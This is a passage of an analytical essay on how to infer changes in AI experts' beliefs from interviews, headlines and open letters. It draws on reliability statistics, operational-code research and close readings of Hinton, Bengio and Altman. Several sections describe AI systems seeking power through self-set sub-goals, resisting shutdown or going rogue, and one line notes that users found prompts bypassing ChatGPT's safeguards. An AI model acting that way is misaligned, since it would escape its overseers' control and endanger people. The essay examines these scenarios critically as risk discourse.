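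Ana's remark about the dictator may mean that she now thinks misuse is easier than she used to believe. Or she may have always thought so, and either the risk has recently become more salient to her or she has only now felt free to mention it. These explanations fit the remark about equally well, but each would lead her to say different things elsewhere. If she had changed her mind, we would expect her to mention what changed it, such as a trial with novices or an answer a chatbot gave her. If she had been keeping quiet, she might say so. If she brings up dictators only when presenters ask about them, the topic should be absent from interviews in which nobody asks.

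We can quantify this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would make the remark if the belief had changed, divided by the probability that she would make it if the belief hadn't. We multiply the odds we gave before hearing the remark by this ratio to get the odds we should give afterwards.

Say there is a 0.6 chance that Ana would make something like the dictator remark in a long interview if she had become more worried about misuse, and a 0.5 chance if she had always thought that bad actors would be hard to stop. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2. If we started with even odds that she had changed her mind, the remark raises them to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%, so we have learned almost nothing from it.

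An expert might say, "I used to think this was decades away, and I no longer do." If her timelines got shorter, the chance of her using these words might be 0.5, because many people in that position would phrase it differently. If her timelines hadn't changed, the chance might be 0.02, since people rarely announce a change of mind they haven't had. The statement is then 25 times as likely if her timelines got shorter, which moves even odds to 25 to 1, or about 96%.

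All four of these numbers are invented, and other values give different results. People may tidy up their past when they tell a story, in which case 0.02 should perhaps be 0.1. The ratio is then 5, and we end at 83%. If we keep 0.02 but start with only a 10% chance that Ana's timelines had changed, we end at 74%. But it is hard to think of sensible numbers that would make the dictator remark nearly as informative.

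Many weak remarks can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Ten such remarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would take us from even odds to 86%. But someone who gives ten interviews in a fortnight mostly repeats herself. If Ana says the same thing about dictators in all ten, we should count it roughly once.

An expert's silence on a topic is also evidence, though usually weak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ana would say in a given interview that her view of misuse had changed if it had, and a 2% chance if it hadn't. The chances that she says nothing are then 70% and 98%, so one silent interview lowers the probability that her view changed from 50% to 42%, which isn't enough to record it as "unchanged".

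### Getting a second reader

Ana's table depends on one person's reading, so a second person should code the same passages from the same written instructions, called a codebook, without seeing the first person's answers. We then measure how well the two agree.

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the percentage of passages on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Suppose they read 20 passages and decide whether each one reports a change in the speaker's beliefs about misuse. Both say "yes" to 2 passages and "no" to 16, and they disagree about the other 2, so they agree on 90% of the passages. But 34 of their 40 answers are "no", and two people who say "no" most of the time will often agree whatever they are reading.

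Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Two answers drawn at random from all 40 would differ about 26% of the time, which is the disagreement expected by chance. The coders disagreed twice, or 10% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.26, or 0.62. If half of all their answers had been "yes", the same two disagreements would have given an alpha of about 0.8. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8 and treat anything between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative.

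Alpha is also unstable with so few passages. If one coder changes a single "yes" to "no", settling one of the two disputes, alpha rises from 0.62 to 0.78. It is therefore best to publish the disputed passages along with alpha, so readers can judge them themselves.

How well coders agree depends on the concept they are coding. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, tested concepts from 14 published political science studies. They separately coded 100 texts from each study, with no training and no discussion of hard cases. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Agreement on a statement of belief such as "Ana became more worried about misuse" would probably fall somewhere in between, because a change in belief is more definite than emotive rhetoric, but coders have to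 infer it more often than an attack on an opponent.

Better instructions greatly improve agreement between coders. On a task about an adversary's domestic politics, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. The same three people coded the same texts both times, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed better with the humans under the new codebook, and the models had no memory of the first round.

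A codebook for AI risk would need rules such as coding a passage as misuse only if someone in it chooses to cause the harm. Coders would count "we can't control it" as alignment difficulty only if "it" is an AI and not a company. They would code a passage as emphasis if the speaker mentions a danger without saying how likely it is or how hard it is to prevent.

Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which consistently push labels in the same direction, and warns that errors can distort conclusions even when agreement is high. If both our coders assume that every mention of "control" is about alignment, they will agree with each other but mislabel each statement Ana made about government control of the industry.

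### Sixty years of reading leaders' minds

Political psychologists have long worked on a similar problem. After the Second World War, the US government wanted help understanding how the Bolsheviks negotiated, and Nathan Leites, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied their beliefs about political strategy. He called these beliefs their "operational code". George (1967), in *The ''Operational Code''*, turned his study into general questions to ask about any leader. Some are about how the political world works, such as whether it is harmonious or full of conflict and how much control a person has over history. Others are about how to act in it, such as how to handle risk.

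At first, scholars answered these questions by reading speeches, letters and biographies, so the answers depended heavily on who was reading. In the 1990s a group led by Stephen Walker replaced the reader with a scoring system based on verbs, which a computer could apply. *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2017) applies the system to Vladimir Putin and illustrates it with his sentence "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is "we", so the action belongs to the speaker's own side. The verb describes a hostile deed, which scores −3 on a scale that runs from punishment (−3) through threats, opposition, support and promises to rewards (+3).

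Researchers scored about a million words that Putin spoke on foreign policy between his first day as acting president and the end of 2016. To measure how friendly he thought the political world was, they took the share of other people's actions that he described as cooperative and subtracted the share that he described as hostile. He scored 0.48, the same as the average for eleven mainstream leaders of the period, while five leaders of rogue states averaged 0.15. Putin stood out in how much control he attributed to his own side, which carried out 34% of the actions he described, compared with 26% for the mainstream leaders.

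Dyson and Parent concluded that Putin's beliefs about international politics were broadly mainstream, apart from extreme aggressiveness towards terrorism and a preoccupation with control. Five years later he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is hard to count the case as a success for the method, but the invasion doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because beliefs can change in five years and George had warned that they are only one cause of a leader's actions.

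*The VICS Test* (Luengas 2020), a master's thesis on the same scoring system, gives an example of how the software can misclassify a statement. In a 2016 campaign speech, Donald Trump complained that America protects rich countries and gets very little for it. The software scores each instance of "We protect South Korea" as a reward, the most cooperative deed on the scale, although Trump was arguing that America should charge more or stop. It would probably make the same mistake with an AI researcher's statement that "chatbots will help terrorists", since helping is normally friendly.

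Operational codes are also too general for our purpose. One of the measures is optimism, and an expert's optimism could fall because of any of the three beliefs. But we can borrow the design. In *Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (2008), Renshon tested whether George W. Bush's core beliefs had changed by scoring Bush's operational code separately in four phases of his political life. We fill in our "before" and "after" columns in the same way, applying the same questions to one person's texts from each dated period.

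### Language models as coders

Social scientists now widely use language models, which don't have to score one verb at a time, to code political texts. The closest example to our task is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026), which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out the 5,317 speeches about AI and work from 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments. The model then labelled whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, separately from what the speaker wanted done about it. A speech could get two labels of each kind, so the model could record both a threat and an opportunity. The study withheld its hypotheses and the speaker's party from the model, and required an excerpt as evidence for each decision.

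The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was about AI and work for 97.8% of the 538 speeches the coder had labelled. On the finer labels, its F1 scores were 0.89 for the diagnosis and 0.88 for the response. (F1 has a maximum of 1 and is high only when most of the labels a model assigns are right and it finds most of the labels it should.) A second person then coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8%, and the F1 score for the response fell to 0.83.

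Other work reports similar error rates. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) uses a model to label whether hosts and guests agree, and it was right on 89% of unseen cases. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) found that models scored leaders' speeches for populism about as accurately as expert coders when given the human coders' training material. Nakamura and colleagues found similar results across their 14 studies. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and all but the oldest of 13 models had an alpha with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also disagreed with one another mainly about the texts that had divided the humans.

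An error rate of 11% does little harm to a study of thousands of speeches if the errors are random. It matters much more for a single expert, where the whole case may rest on one sentence from a podcast. One expert's record is often only a few dozen passages, which two people can read in an afternoon. A language model is more useful for searching ten years of lectures and podcasts for a baseline, and as a third coder whose disagreements point to unclear instructions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, tried the second use on two published codebooks. The models' errors helped them find vague or conflicting rules, and after they fixed those rules, the models made fewer errors on new texts.

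*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) checked 60 passages for each label its model had assigned, and one of the two recurring mistakes was to count a passage that merely discussed a criterion as one that applied it. An expert who says "people keep asking me about bioweapons" has discussed misuse without giving an opinion on it. Translation can also cause errors. The models in *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) did significantly better with speeches in the original language than with machine translations, so it would be better to code Bengio's French interviews in French.

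The wording of the instructions to the model is another weak point. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 coding tasks in which a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant. Anyone who wants to show that Hinton changed his mind about misuse could therefore keep rewording the prompt until the model's labels showed a change. The remedy is to choose the wording using other people's statements, then keep it unchanged for Hinton's.

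Asking several models may not solve these problems, even if the models agree. According to the summary of *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), different models converge on the same estimates of policy positions, much as reliable human coders do. But *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) warns that models often share political tendencies, so we can't treat a panel of them like a panel of separate experts. Famous people are harder still to assess this way. The training data of every recent model probably includes hundreds of articles about how Hinton changed his mind, so three models that agree about a Hinton quote may all be repeating that coverage. Deleting his name from a well-known quote won't help much.

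### When speech is strategic

The main objection to this approach is that people choose their public words for effect. A company founder may play down a danger to reassure investors, and a campaigner may play one up to get a law passed. If so, we could code Ana's interviews perfectly and learn what she wanted listeners to think, but perhaps little about what she believed.

Testing this requires private records to compare with public ones, and these are rare. Saddam Hussein left some of the best. He had thousands of hours of meetings and telephone calls taped so that he could hold his ministers to their promises, and American forces found the tapes after the 2003 invasion. Two political scientists compared 58,000 words of his private talk with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews. They measured how hostile he thought others were, how hostile his own side's actions were, how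 much control he thought he had, and how complex his thinking was. They scored each of these four measures for his speech overall and for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which made sixteen comparisons.

In thirteen of the sixteen, Saddam was on the same side of the average world leader in private as in public. In thirteen, the two scores were also within one standard deviation of each other. The clearest difference was that his private view of the world was more complex, with more words like "possibly" and fewer like "absolutely". He also described the United States as more hostile in public than he did in private. On the whole, though, he seems to have meant what he said. (He may have been performing for his ministers as well, in which case the tapes aren't a perfect record of his beliefs either.)

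The evidence on John F. Kennedy is more mixed. A study from 2000 applied the same verb scoring to his well-known public statements and to newly released records of the Cuban missile crisis, and found that he was belligerent in private when the crisis began. In later work on Kennedy, Renshon was more confident that public statements can reveal private beliefs.

These studies partly answer the objection by making it less plausible that public speech mostly hides what speakers believe, even for politicians, who have stronger reasons to hide their beliefs than most professors do. But the studies tested broad attitudes, such as whether the world is hostile, and our propositions are much narrower. Saddam was also blunt in public, and if experts likewise drop words like "possibly" when they speak publicly, their statements will make their updates look larger and more certain than they are.

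We also can't learn much from the studies about when people changed their minds. Someone can sincerely state a view two years after forming it, for instance because an employer would have objected earlier. Actions can help a little, because they usually require more sacrifice than words. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, Soviet actions that involved such sacrifice influenced White House beliefs more than Soviet statements did, public or private. If Ana gave up her research programme in 2022 to work on AI safety, we should suspect that she was worried before she went on the radio, although we couldn't tell from her new job whether her timelines or her view of alignment had changed.

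The strategy that causes us the most trouble is choosing which sincere concerns to mention to a particular audience. Suppose Ana is equally worried about loss of control and misuse, and a senator gives her five minutes. She may well spend all five on bioweapons, because her listeners already understand weapons. Everything she says is true, but a coder who had only that transcript would conclude that she was worried only about misuse. We can check for this by comparing what she told different audiences in the same few months. If she talks about weapons to politicians and about alignment to other researchers, we should attribute the difference to the audience and not record it as a change in her beliefs.

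## What can be inferred from a warning that mixes misuse with loss of control?

We assumed in our coding rules that each passage is about one danger, either misuse, where someone chooses to cause harm, or loss of control, where nobody can control the AI. Some of the best-known warnings of 2023 are mixed warnings, which raise both dangers without indicating how much each contributes. By reading a mixed warning sentence by sentence, we can often learn what the speaker feared, but seldom whether the fear was new.

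### Hinton's robots

On 2 May 2023, the BBC asked Hinton to elaborate on his remark, published in the New York Times the day before, that it was hard to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. In BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he called his answer a "worst-case scenario" and "kind of a nightmare scenario". He asked us to imagine that a bad actor like Vladimir Putin decided to give robots "the ability to create their own sub-goals" (steps that a system sets itself on the way to a goal somebody gave it). Eventually, he warned, the robots might create sub-goals like "I need to get more power".

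The opening words are about how bad the scenario is and don't tell us how likely he thought it was. The next sentence has a person in it who means harm, which makes it sound like misuse. But all Putin does is let the robots choose their own sub-goals. The danger at the end comes from what the robots choose, and presumably Putin wouldn't want robots that seek power for themselves. So a person does the harm on purpose, but the mechanism is loss of control. (The robots might instead seek power on Putin's behalf, over the people he is fighting. Hinton didn't say whom they would take it from.)

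Even a dictator has a reason to give up some control over his weapons if he wants them to be effective. Hinton explained why in an interview that MIT Technology Review published the same day. He said Putin wouldn't hesitate to make hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and that if you want robots to be good at that, "you don't want to micromanage them" (quoted in NextDraft's *Take the Hinton*).

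Hinton described the same mechanism twice more that week. On 3 May he told a conference that his big worry was that "sooner or later someone" would give AI the ability to create its own sub-goals, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. That someone could be a villain or just a careless engineer. On 5 May, in a PBS interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, he gave the example of a person who wants to get to the airport and so creates the sub-goal of finding a taxi. An AI that can create sub-goals would soon notice that more control makes it easier to achieve almost any goal people give it, even a reasonable one.

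In four days, the person responsible in Hinton's story changed from Putin to "someone" to a user with harmless intentions, while the mechanism stayed the same. The simplest explanation is that Hinton included a bad actor because the BBC had asked about them. The part of a story that stays the same when the question changes is probably closer to the speaker's real worry than a part that appears only when an interviewer asks for it. This suggests that the BBC remark is mainly about loss of control. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Hinton told PBS that he wanted to talk about AI taking over, and he may have left out Putin for that reason.

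### Bengio's genocidal human

Bengio (2023) published a longer mixed warning, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, on 22 May. It defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". The definition doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone, so an AI that kills millions because its owner told it to is rogue, and so is one that kills them by mistake.

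The argument starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a person. A computer that learned as well as we do would surpass us, because it could copy itself many times and pool what the copies learned. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so once they understand the principles of superintelligence, they could build a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. Whatever its builders intended, that AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity.

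Bengio brought in human intentions when he asked how someone might come to build such a system. One route was a "genocidal human" who asks an AI to destroy humanity or a large part of it. Hatred and psychosis already lead some people to violence, he argued, but such people are fairly rare and usually lack the means to kill on that scale. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Safeguards might not stop them, since users had needed only a few months to find prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions.

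Other routes don't require such a person. People might ask an AI to fix climate change, and it might design a virus that decimates the population, because humans are the main obstacle and nobody was clear enough about what counts as harm. An army might tell an AI to destroy the enemy's computer systems, and the AI might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Competition makes these outcomes more likely, because companies and armies will tend to pick the best-performing systems, which may well be the more autonomous ones.

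Because Bengio described the routes separately, we can say more about his beliefs than about Hinton's from the BBC remark. He thought that both deliberate and accidental catastrophes were possible. He called the deliberate route the fastest, and the accidental ones "broader and less well understood". But he gave no probabilities, so we can't tell which he thought more likely. (He also thanked Hinton for feedback on a draft, so their similar military examples shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.)

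The word "rogue" can mislead a coder. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* introduced Bengio's essay as an argument that advanced AI agents could pursue "goals in conflict with human values". That is accurate, but a reader would probably not guess from it that the essay's first route to rogue AI is a human who wants people dead. A month later, the Center for AI Safety's *Catastrophic Risks from AI #5* (2023) treated malicious actors and rogue AIs as two separate hazards, whereas Bengio treats a malicious actor as one possible cause of a rogue AI. So if one expert warns of malicious use and another of rogue AI, they may have the same scenario in mind.

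### Altman's unfinished sentence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a mixed warning in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. At an event held by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, someone in the audience asked him for his best and worst cases for AI. According to *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), a machine-made transcript, he said the best case was so good that he found it hard to imagine, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He went on, "I'm more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term".

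"Accidental misuse" is a strange phrase, because misuse, as we have defined it, involves someone who wants to do harm. Altman started to explain it but broke off. In the machine transcript, the case is one where "someone gets a super powerful", and then he changes the subject. A second transcript, from the newsletter Smoking Robot, leaves out the "a". If he said "a", he was probably about to say that someone gets hold of a super powerful system and might then do great damage without meaning to. If he didn't, he was talking about a person who becomes too powerful, which is hard to do accidentally. The first reading fits "accidental" better, but it would be worth checking the recording to hear whether he said "a".

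His next remarks were clearer. He told the audience that it's not as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil", and he criticized traditional AI safety thinkers for how they imagine such systems. He rejected one picture of loss of control, but not Hinton's, in which the AI needs no malice and seeks power only because power is useful.

Altman then said he could see the accidental misuse case clearly, and that it was impossible to overstate the importance of "AI safety and alignment work". If by misuse he meant bad actors using an obedient AI, alignment would be an odd remedy, since it makes an AI more obedient. He was either counting accidents with badly aligned systems as "misuse" or counting safeguards against bad users as "safety and alignment". Either way, his categories differ from ours, so a coder who classifies the remark as misuse because it contains the word will probably be wrong.

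### Two questions to ask of any scenario

We can sort these scenarios by asking whether a person intends harm and whether the system does what its user wants.

| | The system does what its user wants | The system does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intends harm** | A politician floods an election with fake news. Hinton's robots kill the people Putin wants dead. Bengio's genocidal human gets the massacre he asked for. | Hinton's robots start to seek power for themselves. The genocidal human's AI kills people he meant to spare. Bengio's military AI turns on the enemy's people. |
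| **Nobody intends harm** | A company replaces its staff with AI that works as planned, and only the rich benefit. | Bengio's AI designs a virus to fix the climate. Hinton's AI grabs power while running an errand. |

The top left cell is ordinary misuse, and the bottom right is loss of control that nobody wanted. The bottom left is easy to forget because the AI works and nobody means any harm. Hinton mentioned a risk of this kind to PBS when he said that productivity gains "might just help the rich".

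Several examples fit two cells. Hinton's robots are in the top left while they fight as ordered, and move to the top right once they seek power for themselves. Bengio's genocidal human might want to destroy only part of humanity. The AI has done what he wanted if it stops there, but if it continues, he has lost control of it too.

The military AI is hard to place for a different reason. The army does intend harm, but only to computers. The example belongs in the top row, where the table puts it, if any intended harm counts, but at the bottom right if only the catastrophe counts, because nobody intended that. A codebook would need a rule for which harm the first question is about.

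Altman's remark is the hardest to place. The word "accidental" suggests the bottom row, but if someone "gets super powerful" on purpose, the remark belongs in the top left. Even if the harm is accidental, he didn't say whether the system follows a foolish instruction faithfully or misunderstands a sensible one. "Unclear" is therefore a better entry than a guess at what he meant.

Our definition of loss of control also refers to "human intentions" without specifying whose. An AI that obeys a mass murderer carries out one person's intentions and acts against almost everyone else's. The table counts this as misuse because it classifies cases only by the user's intentions, but the distinction makes little difference to the victims.

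### What the headlines left out

Most people didn't read these statements in full. After Hinton's CBS interview in March 2023, several articles reported that he thought it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Someone who had seen the articles being shared posted *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* on a forum, with a transcript of what came before and after the quote.

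The interviewer began with loss of control, asking whether Hinton shared some people's concern that AI could be massively dangerous because nobody knows what a system so much smarter than us would do. "I do a bit," Hinton answered, and then he moved to politics. He said one of the main issues was the political systems we have, and he wasn't confident that Putin would use AI in ways that help people. If Putin had autonomous lethal weapons, Hinton said, "he'd use them right away".

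Hinton was next asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. After a laugh, he put them between "naught percent and 100 percent", called the outcome "not inconceivable", and said, "That's all I'll say." He then added that sensible people would try to develop AI "so that it doesn't", but he worried about the political system we're in, "where it needs everybody to be sensible".

The articles quoted only two words, which leave out both the hope that sensible people could prevent the disaster and the doubt that everyone would be sensible. Developing AI "so that it doesn't" wipe us out is a matter of alignment. The people who aren't sensible might be dictators, but a company that skips its safety tests to beat a rival would also count.

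The forum author concluded that Hinton seemed more concerned about bad actors misusing AI than about good actors accidentally creating an AI that destroys humanity. The author added that the interview wasn't very strong evidence, and that Hinton might or might not put the chance of extinction above 1%, or above 10%. This was a reasonable guess in March. Hinton had brought up Putin himself when asked about a system smarter than us, which is better evidence that misuse was on his mind than his mention of Putin in the BBC interview, where the question was about bad actors. Yet six weeks later, he said in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) that "the main thing I'm talking about" was superintelligent AI taking over. The guess may have been wrong, or his emphasis may have changed.

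Headlines about Hinton's New York Times interview left out even more. The headline of Prakash's Fortune article gave the difficulty of stopping "bad actors" as Hinton's reason for regretting his career. The interview contains both the regret and the bad actors, but in separate passages, and Fortune linked them. Hinton also told the newspaper that future systems might threaten humanity because they often learn unexpected behaviour from their data. Prakash's article includes Hinton's remark that companies shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", but anyone who read only the headline would have seen only the concern about bad actors.

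The next day, Fortune covered the BBC interview in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023). This time the headline was about AI that begins to "set itself objectives like gaining power", and Putin was mentioned only in the article. The Independent's *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google* also dealt only with the danger from AI itself. Someone who read only Fortune's headlines would have thought that Hinton's concern had shifted from criminals to AI itself between Monday and Tuesday.

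The same article can run under headlines with different meanings. On 2 May, the Associated Press story about Hinton appeared under a neutral title, *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). The Christian Science Monitor ran the agency's story as *Heed the warning signs?*, with a headline in which Hinton "cautions misuse of AI". This version also quotes him saying that chatbots may soon be more intelligent than us.

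Sometimes a news report loses part of a warning by omitting a single sentence. A story in Fortune (2023) on 4 May quoted Hinton on Putin's killer robots but stopped at "He wouldn't hesitate", leaving out the sentence about micromanaging. Without that sentence, the quote is only about a weapon that obeys its user. Business Insider reported his point about sub-goals as a worry that machines could make larger decisions that might be "used for bad", which presents an AI's own plans as something for a person to misuse.

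Headlines also simplified what Altman said. The headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both ...*, includes "lights-out for all of us" but doesn't mention misuse. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out for all'* combines two separate statements. Altman called "lights out" the bad case, then said he was more worried about misuse in the short term. He didn't say that misuse would lead to the bad case, though he may believe it.

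Short quotes also stay in circulation longer than the interviews they come from. For example, TechRadar has since reprinted Hinton's sentence about bad actors as a quote of the day.

### Four tempting inferences

The order in which a speaker mentions risks is weak evidence of which one matters most to them. When PBS asked Hinton what the risks were, he started with fake news, went on to polarization and unemployment, and came last to "the risk that I want to talk about", which was AI taking control. Bengio put the genocidal human first in his essay, but he described it as the "simplest scenario to understand", and writers often start with what is simple. Order is better evidence when an interviewer asks an open question such as "What worries you most?" and the speaker immediately names one danger.

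People may also believe in dangers they don't mention. On 3 May, Bengio told the Associated Press that his "main concern" was how people could exploit AI for nefarious purposes, such as cyberattacks and disinformation (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). The quote doesn't mention AI escaping human control, yet 19 days later he published an essay on that. He probably hadn't changed his mind in between. Just before that quote, he had said that the latest language models could pass for human in conversation, so his "main concern" was about those models, while the essay was about future systems smarter than we are. Elsewhere in the Associated Press article, he said that the long-term dangers were very serious too.

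We can infer more from a speaker's silence about a danger when the speaker claims to be giving a complete list, or when someone asks about the danger directly and gets no answer. An explicit denial is stronger evidence than either. We know that Altman didn't expect an AI to wake up evil because he said so, and we would have learned much less if he had just not mentioned it.

Stronger language doesn't necessarily mean that a speaker thinks the outcome is more likely. "Nightmare" and "lights out" describe how bad an outcome would be, and Altman chose his words after being asked for the worst case. In March Hinton called human extinction "not inconceivable". Six weeks later, in a conference interview in May, he said it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He may simply have been repeating the interviewer's word, rather than expressing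 more worry. Coconote's transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, shows that the interviewer had asked for the worst-case scenario "that you think is conceivable".

Temperament also affects tone. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns and that the main difference was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person". A few days later, Hinton told Amanpour and Company that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. It is therefore risky to compare the tone of two people. It is safer to compare one person's answers to the same question over time, before similar audiences, and a clear change of tone would be some evidence of a change in belief.

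Lastly, a worry that someone expresses now may not be new. The Spectator Australia reported that Hinton had long loathed autonomous weapons and had also worried about bad actors using AI to spread fake news. As we saw, he had paid little attention to the threat to humanity's survival. If that is right, his mixed warnings combined an old worry about misuse with a newer one about control, and readers who hadn't heard him speak about either would have thought both were new. According to O'Brien, Bengio had also warned about automated weapons for years. In a list of Altman's worries, Fortune (2023) recalled that he once said, at least partly as a joke, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". When Hinton made his remark about Putin's robots, he didn't compare his current views with his earlier ones, and the remark comes with no older record, so it can't show by itself that either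 worry was new.

### When the two dangers are one belief

Speakers who mix misuse with loss of control could reply that the two dangers interact, so describing them together is accurate. When PBS asked Hinton whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, he answered, "It's the combination." He explained that defence departments build much of this technology and don't necessarily want "be nice to people" to be its first rule. In that case, bad intentions make alignment harder. In a later interview with One Decision, he said the makers of a battle robot would want to give it goals like "don't get wiped out". A robot with that goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, including its owner.

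Bengio also connected misuse with loss of control. He wrote that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it isn't clear how we would stop other people from building the dangerous kind. So a technical solution wouldn't be enough while some people have reasons to ignore it.

The question "How much of your worry is about misuse?" may have no single answer, because the same catastrophe can require both misuse and loss of control. Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 18%. Of this, 10 percentage points are for a hostile state that builds AI weapons and loses control of them, 5 are for well-meaning people who lose control of an AI, and 3 are for criminals whose AI does exactly what they ask. If nobody wanted to do harm, only the 5 points would remain, so bad actors account for 13. If every AI did what its user wanted, only the 3 points would remain (assuming that weapons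 which obey the hostile state would do too little damage to count as a catastrophe), so loss of control accounts for 15. The two shares add up to 28 points, more than the total, because both include the 10 points for the hostile state.

Ana would be right to say that she fears the combination, but if her 10 points became 20 a year later, that answer wouldn't tell us which belief had changed. She might now think that hostile states were more likely to build such weapons, that the weapons were harder to control, or that they would arrive sooner, and her answer would be equally true in all three cases. The same goes for Hinton's remark about Putin's robots. He would be about as likely to make it whichever belief had changed, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

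A better way to separate fear of misuse from fear of loss of control is to ask the speaker to imagine that one of the dangers is gone. At the May conference, the interviewer asked Hinton whether we would be safe if there were no bad actors. "I don't know," Hinton said, and added that we would be safer than in a world where people have bad intentions and politicians can't even agree to keep assault rifles from teenage boys. He would have said yes if he feared only misuse, and the word "safer" implies that he thought bad actors added to the danger. His answer therefore shows that he took both dangers seriously, which none of his remarks about Putin could establish alone. Brown's otherwise thorough article about the talk omits this exchange.

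The matching question would be whether we would be safe if every AI did exactly what its user wanted. With experts' answers to both questions from 2022 and 2023, we could begin to see whether their views on misuse or on loss of control had changed.

Separating misuse from loss of control also matters for what governments should do. Hinton told Amanpour and Company that countries should be able to cooperate against an AI takeover, as they did to prevent nuclear war, because none of them wants superintelligent machines to take control. He expected cooperation on the other threats to be harder. The robot weapons he described raise both problems, because a dictator might badly want them and still have good reason to fear losing control of them. Whether the dictator would sign a treaty against giving robots their own sub-goals depends on how likely he thinks they are to turn on him.

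## What does signing an open letter show about the signer's beliefs?

People who sign an open letter mostly endorse someone else's words, whereas Hinton used his own when he described Putin's robots. An expert's signature on the pause letter of March 2023 or the extinction statement of that May is not enough to show that the expert had just become more worried about AI.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

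In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs for a six-month pause, and asked governments to impose one if the labs refused. It presented the dangers as four questions: whether we should let machines spread propaganda and falsehoods through our media, let them take over every job, build minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of our civilization. Its other requests included shared safety rules, new regulators, watermarks for AI-made content and liability for harm.

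Very little of the letter is about our three beliefs. On timelines, it describes current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", but it refers to minds that might replace us "eventually", which could mean 2030 or 2130. On alignment, it warns that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems, but someone could accept that this was true in 2023 and still think that ten years of work would fix the problem. On misuse, its first question is about propaganda, but it never mentions anyone with bad intentions. Its firmest claims are that the labs are in an "out-of-control race" and that their leaders shouldn't decide these matters alone. So even if a signer agreed with every word, their signature would mainly show how much they trusted AI companies.

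Signers of the 22-word extinction statement declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement specifies neither a date nor a cause. Extinction could come from an AI that nobody can control or from a plague designed with an AI's help, and the statement's organizers had both kinds of danger in mind. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks spoke of "numerous pathways", including bioweapons.

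Signing the statement therefore commits someone only to a view of the total risk, not to any of the three beliefs. Even that view is loose, because a small chance of extinction may be enough to make something a priority. Amodei signed it, and that October he put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Hendrycks, whose organization released it, gave a p(doom) above 80% that year.

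### What early signers told two students

For an MIT course in spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, as well as nearly every early signer with a connection to MIT. Their 143 emails brought in 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest in writing.

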